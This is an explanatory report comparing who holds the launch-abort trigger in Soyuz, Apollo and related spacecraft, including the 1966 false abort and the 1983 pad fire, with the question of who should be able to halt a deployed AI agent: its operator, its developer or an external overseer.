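# Who should hold the halt switch: ground-only abort in Soyuz, crew-held abort in Vostok and Mercury, and deployed AI systems

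## What an abort switch is and who might hold one

A launch escape system is the set of rockets or ejection seats that carries a crew away from a failing launch vehicle. Spacecraft designers have given different parties the power to trigger it. In the Soyuz, the capsule that has flown Soviet and then Russian crews since 1967, the crew has no trigger. When a Soyuz rocket caught fire on the launch pad in September 1983, the two cosmonauts aboard, Vladimir Titov and Gennadi Strekalov, could not fire the escape rocket from the cabin, according to Evans (2013), in *'We Were Swearing!' Thirty Years Since Russia's Brush With Disaster*. People on the ground had to fire it.

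This followed from how Soviet engineers thought about crews. Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general who oversaw the selection and training of cosmonauts, complained in his private diary in December 1968 about how heavily they had automated the Soyuz. According to the historian Gerovitch, Kamanin thought the engineers had "over-automated" their spacecraft and left the cosmonaut little more than a monitor. Kamanin was thinking of the flight controls, but the escape rocket fits the same pattern, because sensors or ground controllers trigger it rather than the crew.

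People who build, run and regulate AI face a similar choice. A deployed AI system can go wrong, and somebody has to be able to halt it. That could be the organisation that uses the system, the company that built it, or an authority outside both. The Soyuz designers gave the switch to ground controllers rather than the crew, who were most exposed to the danger, and the question is whether that is a good model for AI.

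### What an escape system does and what can trigger it

The escape system of Apollo, the American Moon programme, is a good example of the machinery. According to NASA's *Launch escape subsystem*, a rocket and its lattice tower, together 33 feet tall, stood above the capsule. In an abort, explosive charges cut the capsule loose from the module beneath it. The main motor then burned for 3.2 seconds at about 147,000 pounds of thrust, enough to carry the 13,000-pound capsule a mile from the launch vehicle, and parachutes brought it down. The crew discarded the tower soon after the second stage lit. Any later abort relied on the spacecraft's own engine.

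An abort is the decision to end a launch and carry the crew to safety, without trying to save the rocket. NASA's technical standard for crewed spacecraft does not count an abort system as protection against a catastrophe, because the catastrophe has already happened by the time anyone uses it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, uses the word more widely. Its *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) defines aborting as changing the main aim from accomplishing the mission to ending the flight without harm, whether by shutting off thrust, landing early or blowing up the vehicle. This wider sense is the one that carries over to AI, where "halt" means stopping all or part of a system already in use.

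An escape can be triggered automatically, by the crew, or from the ground. Apollo's automatic trigger acted on sensor readings, with no human decision. It started an escape if two or more first-stage engines lost thrust or the rocket began to turn too fast, and it worked only for the first 100 seconds after liftoff. The commander also had a manual trigger, a hand controller on the arm of the couch, which worked on the pad as well. NASA kept the automatic trigger for failures too fast for a person to react to. It left slower ones, such as a gradual divergence from the flight path, to the crew, who had a gauge for monitoring them.

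Launch control had much less power over an abort. It could light a red lamp marked "Abort" in the cabin and hope that the commander acted on it. On the Soyuz, according to RussianSpaceWeb, the ground can fire the escape rocket by radio from a control station some 30 kilometres away. NASA's current rules for crewed spacecraft also require that ground control be able to start an abort during ascent. NASA reasons that the crew and the ground will probably both have more data than the automatic system, so both should be able to start one.

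### Four parts of holding a switch

"Holding the switch" can refer to four things: seeing the danger, having the right to decide, having a working channel, and bearing the consequences. One party can have any of these without the rest.

Apollo's planners made watching the rocket a separate job because astronauts in a capsule see very little of the rocket under them. A NASA panel chose television and field observers to give people on the ground a view. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, describes the cameras at one pad. Two looked down into the gap between the tower and the rocket, and two more with zoom lenses stood 300 metres away on opposite sides. The people watching the screens could advise an abort but could not perform one.

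In this comparison, halt authority means the recognised right to order a halt, as distinct from the technical ability to carry it out. On Apollo the commander had this authority, and the lamp only conveyed a request. The channel is the physical path from decision to effect, such as a cable, a radio link or a password that still works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a stop button that does nothing when pressed a "pseudo-option". A person who has only pseudo-options cannot, in practice, halt the system.

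In spaceflight, the crew bear the physical consequences of an abort decision. They die if the abort comes too late and endure a violent ride if it comes without cause, while the controller is unhurt either way. No one has a stronger motive to decide correctly, but that alone is not enough reason to give the crew the switch. They may not be able to see a fire, and after years of training they have a strong motive to hope that a warning light is wrong.

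Sterz and colleagues give a similar list. They argue that a person who supervises an AI system can reduce its risks only with causal power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to the working channel, and knowledge to seeing the danger. Self-control is a useful addition, because a supervisor who is unconscious, or whose attention has wandered during a dull shift, cannot use the switch. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) divides the matter in legal terms into what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. Neither scheme treats the consequences as a separate item, although Perez notes that a party that profits from continued operation may have no incentive to interrupt it. This report lists the consequences separately because crew and ground differ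 more sharply on them than on any other item.

There is some evidence that the right to stop a system and the channel for doing so are separate in practice. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently code 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the obstacle for informational and economic harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, was mostly legal, because someone could have intervened but no one clearly had the authority. For physical harms and for systems that act on their own, the obstacle was mostly technical. The exact shares are uncertain because they rest on the models' judgements about what might have happened, but the difference between the two groups is what one would expect if authority and capacity were separate.

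### A purchasing agent and the parties around it

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions (European Commission, *Article 3*). A deployed system is one being used for real work outside the laboratory. Perez defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent has direct access to tools, such as files, browsers and outside services, so it can take actions rather than only describe them.

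Suppose a furniture manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that watches stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders up to a spending limit and pays the invoices. The manufacturer rents access to the agent's AI model from the company that developed it. The model runs on that company's computers, so every decision the agent makes involves a message to them and a reply.

Perez distinguishes the model, which produces only text (for instance, a request to order 4,000 litres of varnish), from the separate, ordinary program that holds the passwords and places the order. Somebody can therefore stop the agent by cutting off the model or by taking away the program's passwords, and different parties control the model and the passwords.

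The manufacturer is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs an AI system in its own work or service. The developer is the company behind the model, which built the system and often hosts it. This report uses "developer" only for that company, although the manufacturer may have written the program itself. An external overseer is a regulator, court or other body outside both. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act calls the operator a "deployer" and the developer a "provider", and uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others.

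Here is how the four parts might fall in the furniture case. The entries are typical rather than universal, since contracts and laws differ.

| Party | What it sees | What it may decide | What it can reach | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the manufacturer) | Its own stock, orders and bank balance | Whether its agent runs | The program, its passwords, the bank account | Money, and a factory without materials |
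| Developer | Requests to its model from many customers, where its contracts allow it to look | Who may use the model, and on what terms | The model and each customer's access to it | Fees, reputation, possible liability |
| External overseer | What the other two report, or what it can compel | Whatever the law grants it | Usually nothing directly; it gives orders to the other two | Public confidence, and its case if a court reviews the order |

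### Missed halts, false halts and safe states

A switch can fail its holder in two opposite ways. A missed halt is a necessary one that came too late or not at all, and a false halt is one that nobody needed. Perez illustrates both with the red button beside an escalator, one of the simplest stop controls. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The button worked and anyone there was allowed to press it, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without doing so. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

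Officials in Washington had worried about the opposite failure, that pranksters would press the escalator stop buttons and the sudden stop would throw riders off their feet, so they left the buttons unadvertised. They ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider by catching their clothing. Making a button easier to find reduces missed halts but makes false ones more likely.

The purchasing agent has both problems in a milder form. If it orders varnish in drums instead of litres on a Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday, the missed halt leaves the manufacturer with far too much varnish. If the developer cuts the agent off over a pattern that only looked like fraud, the production line may run out of glue. Spacecraft engineers take mistaken halts seriously. NASA's standard for crewed spacecraft requires that a system tolerate at least one inadvertent action by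 anyone who commands it, including ground controllers, without catastrophe.

Stopping a system must also leave it in a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm. This is often different from being switched off. An Apollo abort in the first 30 seconds of a Saturn V flight left the rocket's engines running, because range safety rules forbade cutting them so early, when the rocket would fall close to where it started. The AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to bring it "to a halt in a safe state", though Perez points out that the requirement leaves open what a safe state is. Stopping the purchasing agent doesn't cancel the orders it has already sent, so a safe state would also require someone to confirm or cancel them and someone to know what the company owes.

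### A candidate matching of roles

In a natural analogy between Soyuz and AI, the crew corresponds to the operator, the ground to the developer, and an independent safety officer to the external overseer. The operator takes part in the activity and suffers first if it fails. The developer is elsewhere but has a link to the machine and engineers who know it. The safety officer has a different switch from the crew's.

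American launch sites have a range safety officer who is responsible for protecting the public. Rockets there carry a flight termination system, which lets people on the ground destroy a vehicle that veers off course. Before the crewed lunar flight Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, engineers found a fault in the equipment that communicates with this system. NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) stated that the launch would be "no-go" without assurance that the system would work, and the rocket lifted off only after engineers had resolved the fault and run a test. The astronauts' escape system was separate and became available 50 seconds before the flight termination system was armed.

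The two switches protect different people, and they can conflict. NASA (2023) warns in a technical bulletin that commercial termination systems developed for uncrewed rockets adequately protect the public and the ground crew but not the people on board, because they lack controls against accidental firing during a crewed ascent and protection for a crew that is trying to abort. An AI overseer would be in a comparable position if it halted the purchasing agent to protect suppliers or consumers at the manufacturer's expense. NASA also has a form of independent oversight that holds no destruct switch. Its Technical Authorities review a programme's safety decisions, with authority that traces back to the head of the agency and funding from outside the programme. They work inside NASA, so they fall short of an external overseer, but their separate funding is worth copying.

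All of this is a hypothesis, and it could fail at any of the four parts. The case for a ground-held switch is strongest when ground controllers can see a danger that the crew cannot, as with the Soyuz fire in 1983. A developer would need a comparable advantage over its customers, at least for some kinds of danger. It would also need a recognised right to stop a customer's system, a channel that still works when that system is misbehaving, and losses from a halt small enough, relative to the harm at stake, that it would not hesitate.

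The balance between the risks of a needless halt and a late one would also have to be similar. The backup radio command on the Soyuz needed simultaneous action from two locations, a requirement meant to reduce the chance of an accidental abort, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Soyuz T-10A* (2019). The same requirement also delayed an abort by seconds. Whether a similar tradeoff makes sense for AI depends on how fast the harm grows and how many people a needless halt would hurt, which can be a large number for a model with thousands of customers. The comparison also assumes three separate parties. A developer that runs its own chatbot for the public is both operator and developer, so only the overseer is outside the cabin in this comparison.

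## How the Soyuz escape system is triggered

If a Soyuz rocket fails after lift-off, nobody normally has to decide to abort. Sensors detect the failure, and onboard equipment separates the crew from the rocket within seconds. The Gagarin Cosmonaut Training Center's *Soyuz Crew Operations Manual (SoyCOM)* (1999) calls the system "fully automatic".

"Ground-only" therefore describes only the manual trigger, which people on the ground operate. In flight, the automatic trigger usually starts the abort. Soyuz crews have had to escape from a failing rocket three times. Equipment started the abort in 1975 and 2018, and people on the ground started it in 1983, during the launch pad fire.

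An AI company that copied the Soyuz faithfully would first build an automatic trigger that stops the system without human approval. It would also move the halt switch from the operator to the developer, whose staff would handle situations in which the company did not trust the trigger.

### The failures that the engineers chose to detect

Work on the escape system began in 1961 at OKB-1, Sergei Korolev's design bureau. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Emergency Escape Socket*, the bureau's engineers had accepted that they probably couldn't save the crew of their earlier capsules, Vostok and Voskhod, from a major failure early in the launch. For Soyuz, they wanted to be able to rescue the crew at any point on the way to orbit. The hardest case was a rocket exploding on the pad, because an ejection seat might not throw a cosmonaut far enough from the blast or protect him from falling debris.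 In 1962 they studied the problem with the Flight Research Institute and concluded that solid-fuel rockets should pull the whole capsule away. They thought an explosion was unlikely above the dense atmosphere, so for that part of the flight they planned only to separate the capsule and land it.

An escape system can fire automatically only if engineers have defined what counts as a failure. In 1964 Konstantin Bushuev, a senior designer at the bureau, held a meeting with Boris Chertok and other leading engineers to agree on a list of likely failures, based on their experience with Vostok launches. The conditions the system checks for include early stage separation, loss of pressure in a combustion chamber, and loss of control over the rocket. The engineers then added equipment to the rocket to detect them.

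The sensors for loss of control use gyroscopes. A spinning gyroscope keeps pointing in the same direction relative to the stars, so a growing angle between it and the rocket normally means that the rocket has turned off course. If the angle passes a set limit, the sensors start an abort. The spacecraft also carries a sensor for weightlessness. Everything on board becomes weightless when the engines stop pushing, so weightlessness earlier than planned suggests that the engines have failed.

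Both sensors measure indirect signs of danger (an angle, an absence of thrust), which can be misleading. They can also miss a danger. A fire at the base of the rocket, for example, may not change the rocket's angle or thrust until it is too late. The engineers therefore added a radio command that lets a person on the ground start an abort for any reason they find convincing. The transmitting station has a backup antenna.

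### Six phases from the pad to orbit

The Soyuz has three modules: a living module at the top, the descent module with the crew's seats in the middle, and an instrument module at the bottom. Only the descent module can survive re-entry. A streamlined shell called the fairing encloses all three during the early ascent, and the escape rocket stands on top of it. In 1965 the engineers discovered that they could not pull the whole fairing off the instrument module without a collision, so they divided it. In an abort, the upper part of the fairing flies away with the top two modules, and the lower part stays on the launch rocket with the instrument module.

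The Gagarin Cosmonaut Training Center divides the escape system's operation into six phases. The first begins when controllers arm the system, which they did 15 minutes before launch on the original Soyuz and later 30 minutes before. Until lift-off, only the Launch Director can send the emergency signal, by radio link from the launch control bunker.

Everything after that signal is automatic. The descent module separates from the instrument module, and both chambers of the main escape motor light. After 1.8 seconds, steering motors start firing in a pattern that depends on the wind and the location of the launch facilities. After four seconds, motors on the fairing add more height. At the top of the climb, the descent module separates from the living module, and another motor pushes the fairing and the living module aside so they do not hit it. A parachute then opens on a shortened schedule.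 RussianSpaceWeb puts the height reached at 1 to 1.5 kilometres, enough for a parachute landing.

The later phases use less and less of this machinery.

| Phase | Period | What can start an abort | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arming to lift-off | The Launch Director's radio signal only | The full sequence described above |
| 2 | Lift-off to 20 seconds | Sensors, or the ground by radio | The escape motors fire, but the rocket's own engines keep running |
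| 3 | 20 seconds until the escape rocket drops away, at about 115 to 121 seconds | The same | The rocket's engines stop. One chamber of the main escape motor and one steering motor fire |
| 4 | Until the fairing comes off, at about 156 to 165 seconds | The same | The fairing motors fire in two groups, 0.32 seconds apart |
| 5 | Until the "preliminary separation" command | The same | No escape motor is left. The rocket's engines stop, and the ordinary separation devices free the crew |
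| 6 | Until the third stage shuts down, at about 526 seconds | The same | The whole spacecraft leaves the third stage and divides only at re-entry |

The manual identifies the sender of the emergency signal only for phase one. The entries for the other phases combine the manual with RussianSpaceWeb's account, in which the radio command is available alongside the sensors and is not limited to the pad. The manual's English text also lists "emergency ignition" of the rocket's engines in phase three, which must be a mistranslation of "shutdown", since the engines are already burning.

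In a phase-two abort, the engines keep running so that the rocket crashes as far as possible from the launch site. Twenty seconds after lift-off, it has climbed only 800 metres. Apollo had a similar rule. By phase six, the spacecraft is moving so fast that an abort may leave it in an unplanned orbit. The crew could then need more than half an hour of life support, so they keep all three modules. The engineers had to work out a separate safe state for each phase of the launch.

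### What the crew sees and does

When the escape system detects a failure, a red light marked "Launch Vehicle Failure" comes on in the cabin, a second red light flashes, and an intermittent tone sounds. The crew's job is to report these signals to launch control and prepare for the acceleration. They have a key to silence the tone but no key to fire the escape rocket.

Ground controllers, who can fire the escape system, follow the rocket by watching it from the bunker while it is visible, reading its telemetry, and listening to the crew report what their panel shows. The crew therefore help detect danger, but during launch they have neither the authority to order an abort nor a means of carrying one out.

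Soviet designers left some serious commands to cosmonauts. At the end of the ascent, an automatic command should separate the spacecraft from the third stage. If it does not come, the crew have 15 seconds to set two switches, open the covers on two keys and press both keys together. The panel in front of them also has a group of keys for what the Gagarin Cosmonaut Training Center calls critical commands, partly because their effects are irreversible.

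In orbit the crew have still more power. The ground normally takes precedence, and the crew's main command keyboards do not work while a radio command is arriving. But if the spacecraft loses contact with mission control and time is short, the commander may decide on an urgent return to Earth. To prepare for this, controllers send the space station crew a form on most days that lists, for each orbit, when to fire the engine and how strongly.

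There is nothing comparable during launch. If the radio link failed while the rocket was still on the pad, the crew could not take over from the Launch Director. So the Soyuz design deals well with an incapacitated holder, but only when events move slowly enough for the crew to take over.

### The accidental firing of 14 December 1966

The worst accident involving the Soyuz escape system was an unnecessary abort. RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse* reconstructs it from the memoirs and diaries of people who were there.

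On 14 December 1966 the bureau tried to launch the second Soyuz, without a crew, from Site 31 at Baikonur. The engines lit, but automatic equipment detected a problem in one of the boosters and shut the engines down. The rocket stood on the pad, apparently stable. Anatoly Kirillov, who was in charge of the launch, sent his officers out to secure it and then left the bunker with Vasily Mishin, Korolev's successor. Mishin later recalled coming close enough to touch the frost on the rocket.

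About 27 minutes after the shutdown, while people were working around the rocket, the escape system fired. It carried away the empty capsule, which landed safely by parachute. The explosive charges that had cut the capsule loose also ignited coolant leaking from severed pipes, and the pumps kept supplying more. The fire spread to the propellant left in the instrument module and then to the rocket's tanks. Because it spread slowly at first, most people had about two minutes to run.

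Three men died. Major Leonid Korostylev sheltered behind a concrete wall at the edge of the pad and suffocated. Two conscripts, sent to check the passages under the pad, inhaled oxygen vapour that lingered there and died the next day. The largest explosion broke windows a kilometre away, and officials expected the pad to be out of use until at least May 1967.

The cause was one of the stand-in measurements, the rocket's tilt. Technicians had switched off the rocket's control system, but its gyroscopes kept spinning under their own momentum and pointing in the same direction relative to the stars. As the Earth turned, carrying the rocket with it, the sensors registered a growing angle, just as they would have if the rocket had been tipping over. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, or just under seven degrees in 27 minutes. That is very close to the seven-degree limit Kamanin mentioned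 in his diary, where he recorded an early, mistaken theory that a service arm had tilted the rocket. The escape system still had power because it was meant to protect a crew on the pad as well as in flight.

The engineers had received a warning three days earlier, on 11 December, when the same coolant leaked and caught fire in a live test of the escape system. The fire stayed small because the test spacecraft had no propellant in its tanks and its pumps were not working. The bureau thought an escape from the pad very unlikely and was in a hurry to launch, and it did not analyse the result further.

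Afterwards the engineers decided to block all in-flight emergency commands until the rocket had confirmed its own lift-off. They also planned a way to switch off the escape system remotely after a cancelled launch, and a coolant that would not burn. The block probably explains why, in the 1999 manual, only the Launch Director can start an abort on the pad. If so, the designers accepted a higher risk of missing a necessary abort on the pad to prevent another false one. That was reasonable after three deaths, but it meant that a crew on the pad depended on one person noticing the danger and one kind of signal getting through.

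The bureau had built a radio channel for firing the escape rocket without deciding who should use it or when. Chertok told the State Commission, which oversaw the launches, that the bureau had no list of conditions for firing the rocket by radio. Because there was no such list, the channel was out of order on the day of the accident. The commission decided not to rely on it for the next launch attempt either.

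The accident also shows that people on the ground are safe, whichever way an abort decision goes, only while they stay in the bunker. The false abort of 1966 killed three people on the ground, though the spacecraft carried no crew.

Early in 1969 a technical problem stopped the launch of the cosmonaut Vladimir Shatalov. With the accident in mind, officials asked him to get out of the spacecraft before anyone tried to fix the problem, according to RussianSpaceWeb.

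### The automatic aborts of 1975 and 2018

On 5 April 1975 Vasili Lazarev and Oleg Makarov took off for a 60-day stay on the Salyut 4 space station. In Drew Ex Machina's account, the escape rocket dropped away as planned 150 seconds into the flight. At 288 seconds the rocket's core stage shut down and the third stage lit, but the two stages were still partly attached. The rocket began to roll and pitch heavily. Four seconds after ignition it had turned past the preset limit of ten degrees off course, so the automatic system shut down the engine. A "Booster Failure" alarm sounded in the cabin.

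The spacecraft was then 145 kilometres up. It used its own engine to move clear, separated into its three modules and fell back steeply. The crew endured a peak of 21.3 times the force of gravity, compared with three to four in a normal return. Their capsule landed on a snow-covered mountain, rolled down the slope and stopped 150 metres short of a sheer drop when its parachute lines caught on vegetation. Although the abort was justified, Lazarev reportedly had internal injuries and never returned to flight status.

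Investigators traced the failure to vibration, which had closed an electrical relay and set off one of the two sets of stage-separation charges too early. The explosion cut the wires to the other set, so the rocket could not complete the separation.

The abort of 11 October 2018 came earlier in the flight. Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague were about 50 kilometres up, on their way to the International Space Station in Soyuz MS-10, when a side booster struck the rocket's core during separation. The rocket had already jettisoned its escape rocket but still had its fairing, which made this a phase-four abort, and the motors on the fairing pulled the crew clear. They experienced six to seven g and landed in good health less than 20 minutes after lift-off. An investigating commission found that workers had deformed a ball joint while assembling the rocket.

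The original Soyuz had no immediate means of escape in this part of the flight. According to RussianSpaceWeb, engineers noticed the gap when they redesigned the system for the Soyuz T, introduced around 1980, and added the extra motors to the fairing to close it. A crew first needed those motors almost four decades later.

A crew-held trigger probably would not have helped in either case. The alarm in the 1975 cabin was part of the same automatic response that shut down the engine, so a cosmonaut who waited for it would have pressed the button after the abort had already begun. These two flights are good evidence for the automatic trigger, but they provide very little evidence about whether the ground or the crew should hold the manual one, because nobody used a manual trigger on either flight.

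MS-10 also shows that the current spacecraft, the Soyuz MS, still has the automatic abort and the fairing motors. The evidence for the rest of the system is less direct. RussianSpaceWeb describes the ground radio station as still in use and reports that all later versions kept the design tested for the Soyuz T, although engineers have since made the escape rocket lighter. Its account includes no trigger for the crew. The rule that only the Launch Director can start an abort on the pad very likely still holds, but this is an inference, because the 1999 manual covers an older model, the Soyuz TM.

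SpacePolicyOnline's *Soyuz MS-25 Crew Launch Aborts Seconds Before Liftoff* (2024) reports that an automated system cancelled a crewed launch on 21 March 2024 with 20 seconds to go. Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, blamed a voltage problem in ground equipment. The rocket stayed on the pad and the escape system did not fire. On the pad, then, equipment can cancel a launch by itself, which causes a delay, but a person must trigger an escape, which destroys the mission and can kill people nearby. The equivalent for an AI system would be to let software pause an agent freely but require a human decision before anything drastic, such as cutting off every customer at once.

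### Why the crew has no trigger

Neither the training centre's manual nor RussianSpaceWeb's history of the escape system contains a reason for leaving the crew without a trigger. Historians have, however, documented the spacecraft designers' general attitude to automation. Gerovitch describes how they regarded it as a remarkable achievement, though Kamanin complained about it. Chertok, who took part in the 1964 meeting on failure sensors, was proud that the Soyuz could dock without human involvement. Engineers who thought this way may never have seriously considered a crew trigger, though that too is a guess.

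Other explanations are later inferences from the design. The crew's poor view of the rocket and the speed of some failures are reasons to add a ground trigger and an automatic one, but they don't explain why the crew should have none. NASA wants the ground to be able to start an abort, partly because the crew might be incapacitated, but it has kept the crew's own trigger.

Fear of a false abort is a better explanation, because it is the only one of these that counts against any extra trigger. Each additional person with a button could press it by mistake. The 1966 accident shows how much harm a false abort can do, but it cannot be the original reason, because the engineers had chosen their sensors and the radio command by 1964, and Korolev, who approved the design, died in January 1966. The false abort also came from a sensor, not a person. At most, the accident made later engineers reluctant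 to add another way of firing the rocket.

General distrust of cosmonauts also fits the evidence poorly, given the separation keys and the commander's right to return from orbit. More likely, the designers expected the sensors to be faster than any crew during launch and the ground to be better informed on the pad, and saw no remaining case that justified the risk of a third trigger. If so, they excluded the crew because they assumed fast sensors and a well-informed ground, and anyone who cites Soyuz to deny an AI operator its own halt switch would have to show that both assumptions hold for AI.

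## The launch pad fire of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Vladimir Titov and Gennadi Strekalov were about to leave for a three-month stay on the Salyut 7 space station when their fully fuelled rocket caught fire beneath them. No sensor triggered an abort. The launch director saw the flames through a periscope, and the crew escaped a few seconds before the rocket exploded.

The ground-held trigger worked, but with so little time to spare that it matters what caused the delay and whether a handle in the cabin would have shortened it.

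### From the valve to the escape

About 90 seconds before the planned lift-off, a valve in one of the rocket's side boosters malfunctioned. According to Drew Ex Machina, it let pressurised nitrogen into the pump that supplies the engine with kerosene. The pump had no fuel in it yet, so it spun far faster than it was designed to and broke, and kerosene leaked out at the base of the rocket. In The Space Review's *Something goes boom in the night*, which draws on Russian magazines and memoirs, the valve had instead been installed incorrectly, fuel rushed into the pump too fast, and a turbine blade tore off and made the spark that started the fire. Both accounts attribute the fire to a faulty valve and a pump that ran out of control.

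Alexei Shumilin, the launch director, and Aleksandr Soldatenkov, the rocket's technical leader, each watched the rocket through a periscope from an underground bunker near the pad. At first they could not see the fire, and they kept giving the routine commands. Flames appeared at the bottom of the rocket about a minute before launch, just after the command "Pressurization". Within six seconds Shumilin was shouting into a telephone that there was a fire and repeating the word "Dnestr". Seconds later Soldatenkov said the same word into another telephone.

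The controllers used a new code word for an abort at every launch, and that night's was "Dnestr", the name of a river. Two junior officers were listening for it at a command station about 30 kilometres away, Senior Lieutenant Shevchenko on Shumilin's line and Lieutenant Mochalov on Soldatenkov's. They sat in separate rooms. Each had a button, and the station would transmit the abort command only if both men pressed within five seconds of each other. Shevchenko pressed his immediately, and Mochalov pressed his with one second to spare.

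The radio channel had improved greatly since the 1966 accident. By 1983 it had designated users, a code word and officers on duty at the other end. Shumilin and Soldatenkov had each worked on dozens of Soyuz launches and had trained for this emergency, but neither had faced it before.

The escape rocket fired 1.2 seconds after the command, 48 seconds before the planned lift-off. Most accounts put the peak acceleration at 14 to 17 g. The Space Review gives about 10 g and adds that Titov once said 18. The burning rocket collapsed and exploded a few seconds later, and the capsule came down by parachute about four kilometres away. American intelligence analysts used satellite photographs to place the recovery site 3.7 kilometres from the pad. The cosmonauts had bruises but no serious injuries.

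The table below combines the two accounts and shows events on the ground beside those in the cabin. Most of the times are estimates, counted forward from the first visible flames and back from the escape.

| Seconds before planned lift-off | On the ground | In the cabin |
|---|---|---|
| About 90 | The valve malfunctions and the pump breaks | The crew finish their checks, with music playing |
| About 60 | Flames become visible through the periscopes | A first wave of vibration begins and lasts 3.4 seconds |
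| About 54 | Shumilin gives the code word and Shevchenko presses | About four seconds of calm |
| About 50 | Mochalov presses | A second, stronger wave of vibration |
| 48 | The escape rocket fires | The capsule leaves the pad |
| About 44 | The rocket collapses and explodes | The crew are still climbing |

### Where the accounts conflict

The delay between seeing the fire and escaping from it was probably ten to twelve seconds. Drew Ex Machina and Evans both give about ten. The individual steps add up to about 11 seconds at most, with up to six before Shumilin spoke, about four between the two buttons, and 1.2 for the equipment. Spacefacts' *Launch failures* gives 20 seconds, counted from a first attempt to fire the escape system by cable. If that figure is right, controllers had seen the fire almost 70 seconds before launch. This is consistent with "about a minute", but Spacefacts does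 not explain what filled the extra time, and the shorter figure has better support.

Estimates of the margin between the escape and the destruction of the rocket range from two to six seconds. The Space Review and Drew Ex Machina both give three or four, which is the best figure available. The figure of six may come from an official who later described the Soviet programme as having been "six seconds from a Soviet Challenger", referring to the American shuttle that broke up in 1986. The exact number matters for judging the two-button rule, because the rule delayed the escape by about as long as the whole margin. Evans thinks it immaterial because the cosmonauts escaped so narrowly on any estimate, and that is true if the question is only how lucky they were.

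The time the fire started is less certain. The Space Review puts it at 1 minute 48 seconds before launch, which is earlier than the valve fault that caused it in the other accounts. TASS's *Survivor of 1983 space launch emergency comments on Soyuz MS-10 incident* puts it at 48 seconds, by which time the crew had already left. Perhaps somebody confused the two events, since 48 appears in all of these times. The Moscow Times' *Cosmonaut Strekalov Dead at 64* puts it less than 15 seconds before launch, which is certainly too late.

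A more important disagreement is about the cables. According to Drew Ex Machina, the fire had burned through the command lines to the escape system before Shumilin noticed any flames, so he had to use the radio instead. Evans and Spacefacts agree. The Space Review does not mention cables and treats the two telephones as the normal procedure. Burnt cables are plausible in a fire at the base of a rocket, but none of the three accounts that report them names a particular witness or document as its source. The evidence that the successful command went by radio is much stronger, because RussianSpaceWeb also describes the radio station and its use in 1983.

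*Russia's history of aborted manned space launches* (2018) gives another version, in which the automatic abort sequence failed and controllers took over. There was probably no automatic sequence to fail, because the engineers had decided after 1966 to block the sensors' commands until lift-off.

James Oberg, an American writer who spent years uncovering Soviet space secrets, gives a different account of Shumilin's role. In a comment under Drew Ex Machina's article, he recalled meeting Shumilin at Baikonur around 1995. Shumilin confirmed that he had run down a corridor to another command panel and pushed the backup button. This is hard to reconcile with the account that places him at a periscope, speaking into a telephone while lieutenants 30 kilometres away press the buttons.

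The telephone version is better supported, because it names all four men, their ranks and their stations, and rests on two published Russian accounts. Oberg heard his version from Shumilin in person, which counts for a lot, but he wrote it down many years later in a short comment. Shumilin may have run somewhere, perhaps to try the cable route first. That would help explain a delay of 20 seconds but would not fit easily into ten.

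### Whom Shumilin and Soldatenkov answered to

The two men who had to agree came from different organisations. Shumilin was an officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the branch of the Soviet military that ran the launch, and headed a directorate at Baikonur. The Space Review describes him as in charge of launch operations for the "customer". Soldatenkov was a senior designer at the organisation that built the rocket, and was in charge of operations for the "vendor". That organisation was probably the successor to a branch of Korolev's design bureau in Kuibyshev, now Samara, which had taken over developing and producing this family of rockets in the 1960s.

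In AI terms, this was an all-must-agree rule between an operator and a developer, and either could prevent an abort by staying silent. If Soldatenkov had been away from his periscope, or his telephone had been dead, Shumilin's code word would have reached only one lieutenant and there would have been no abort. The accounts describe no substitute for either man.

The rule was meant to prevent an accidental abort. Two officers from the same service would have done this equally well, and no account explains why the second person represented the builder. He may simply have been the other senior person at a periscope. So the rule divided the power to abort between operator and developer, but there is no evidence that anyone intended it to let one organisation check the other.

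NPO Energia, the firm responsible for the Soyuz spacecraft, had no part in giving the code word, although Strekalov was one of its engineers. Nobody outside the launch had a part in it either, so the arrangement had no equivalent of an external overseer. The operator and the developer were both on the ground, and the crew filled neither role. During the countdown the cosmonauts would be the first hurt by a failure but could not stop it, like workers in a factory whose managers and software supplier jointly control an AI purchasing agent.

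The two organisations agreed quickly because their representatives were watching the same unmistakable fire through their own periscopes. An AI operator and developer would rarely share such clear evidence. If a manufacturer's agent were placing strange orders, the manufacturer would see the orders while the developer would see only requests to its model, and either might need hours to convince the other.

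### Three causes of delay

Detection probably took the most time. If the fire started soon after the valve fault, it burned for up to 30 seconds before anyone saw it, or closer to 48 by The Space Review's chronology. Nobody could have acted on a fire they hadn't seen, however many people had a trigger. A heat sensor or a camera at the base of the rocket might have helped, but a faster procedure for giving the order would not have. Once the flames were visible, Shumilin needed up to six seconds to recognise the emergency and speak, which is quick for someone seeing one for the first time in his career.

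According to Evans, the rocket was beginning to lean before the escape, and its tilt sensors might in principle have detected the lean. But if the block introduced after 1966 was still in place, the sensors could not have triggered an abort.

The delay caused by the lost cables is the most uncertain. If the fire destroyed them before Shumilin looked, and he went straight to the telephone, he spent no time trying them, and their loss delayed him only by leaving a slower route that depended on two calls and two buttons. If he tried the cables first, he lost some seconds there as well, though the ten-second chronology leaves room for hardly more than one or two.

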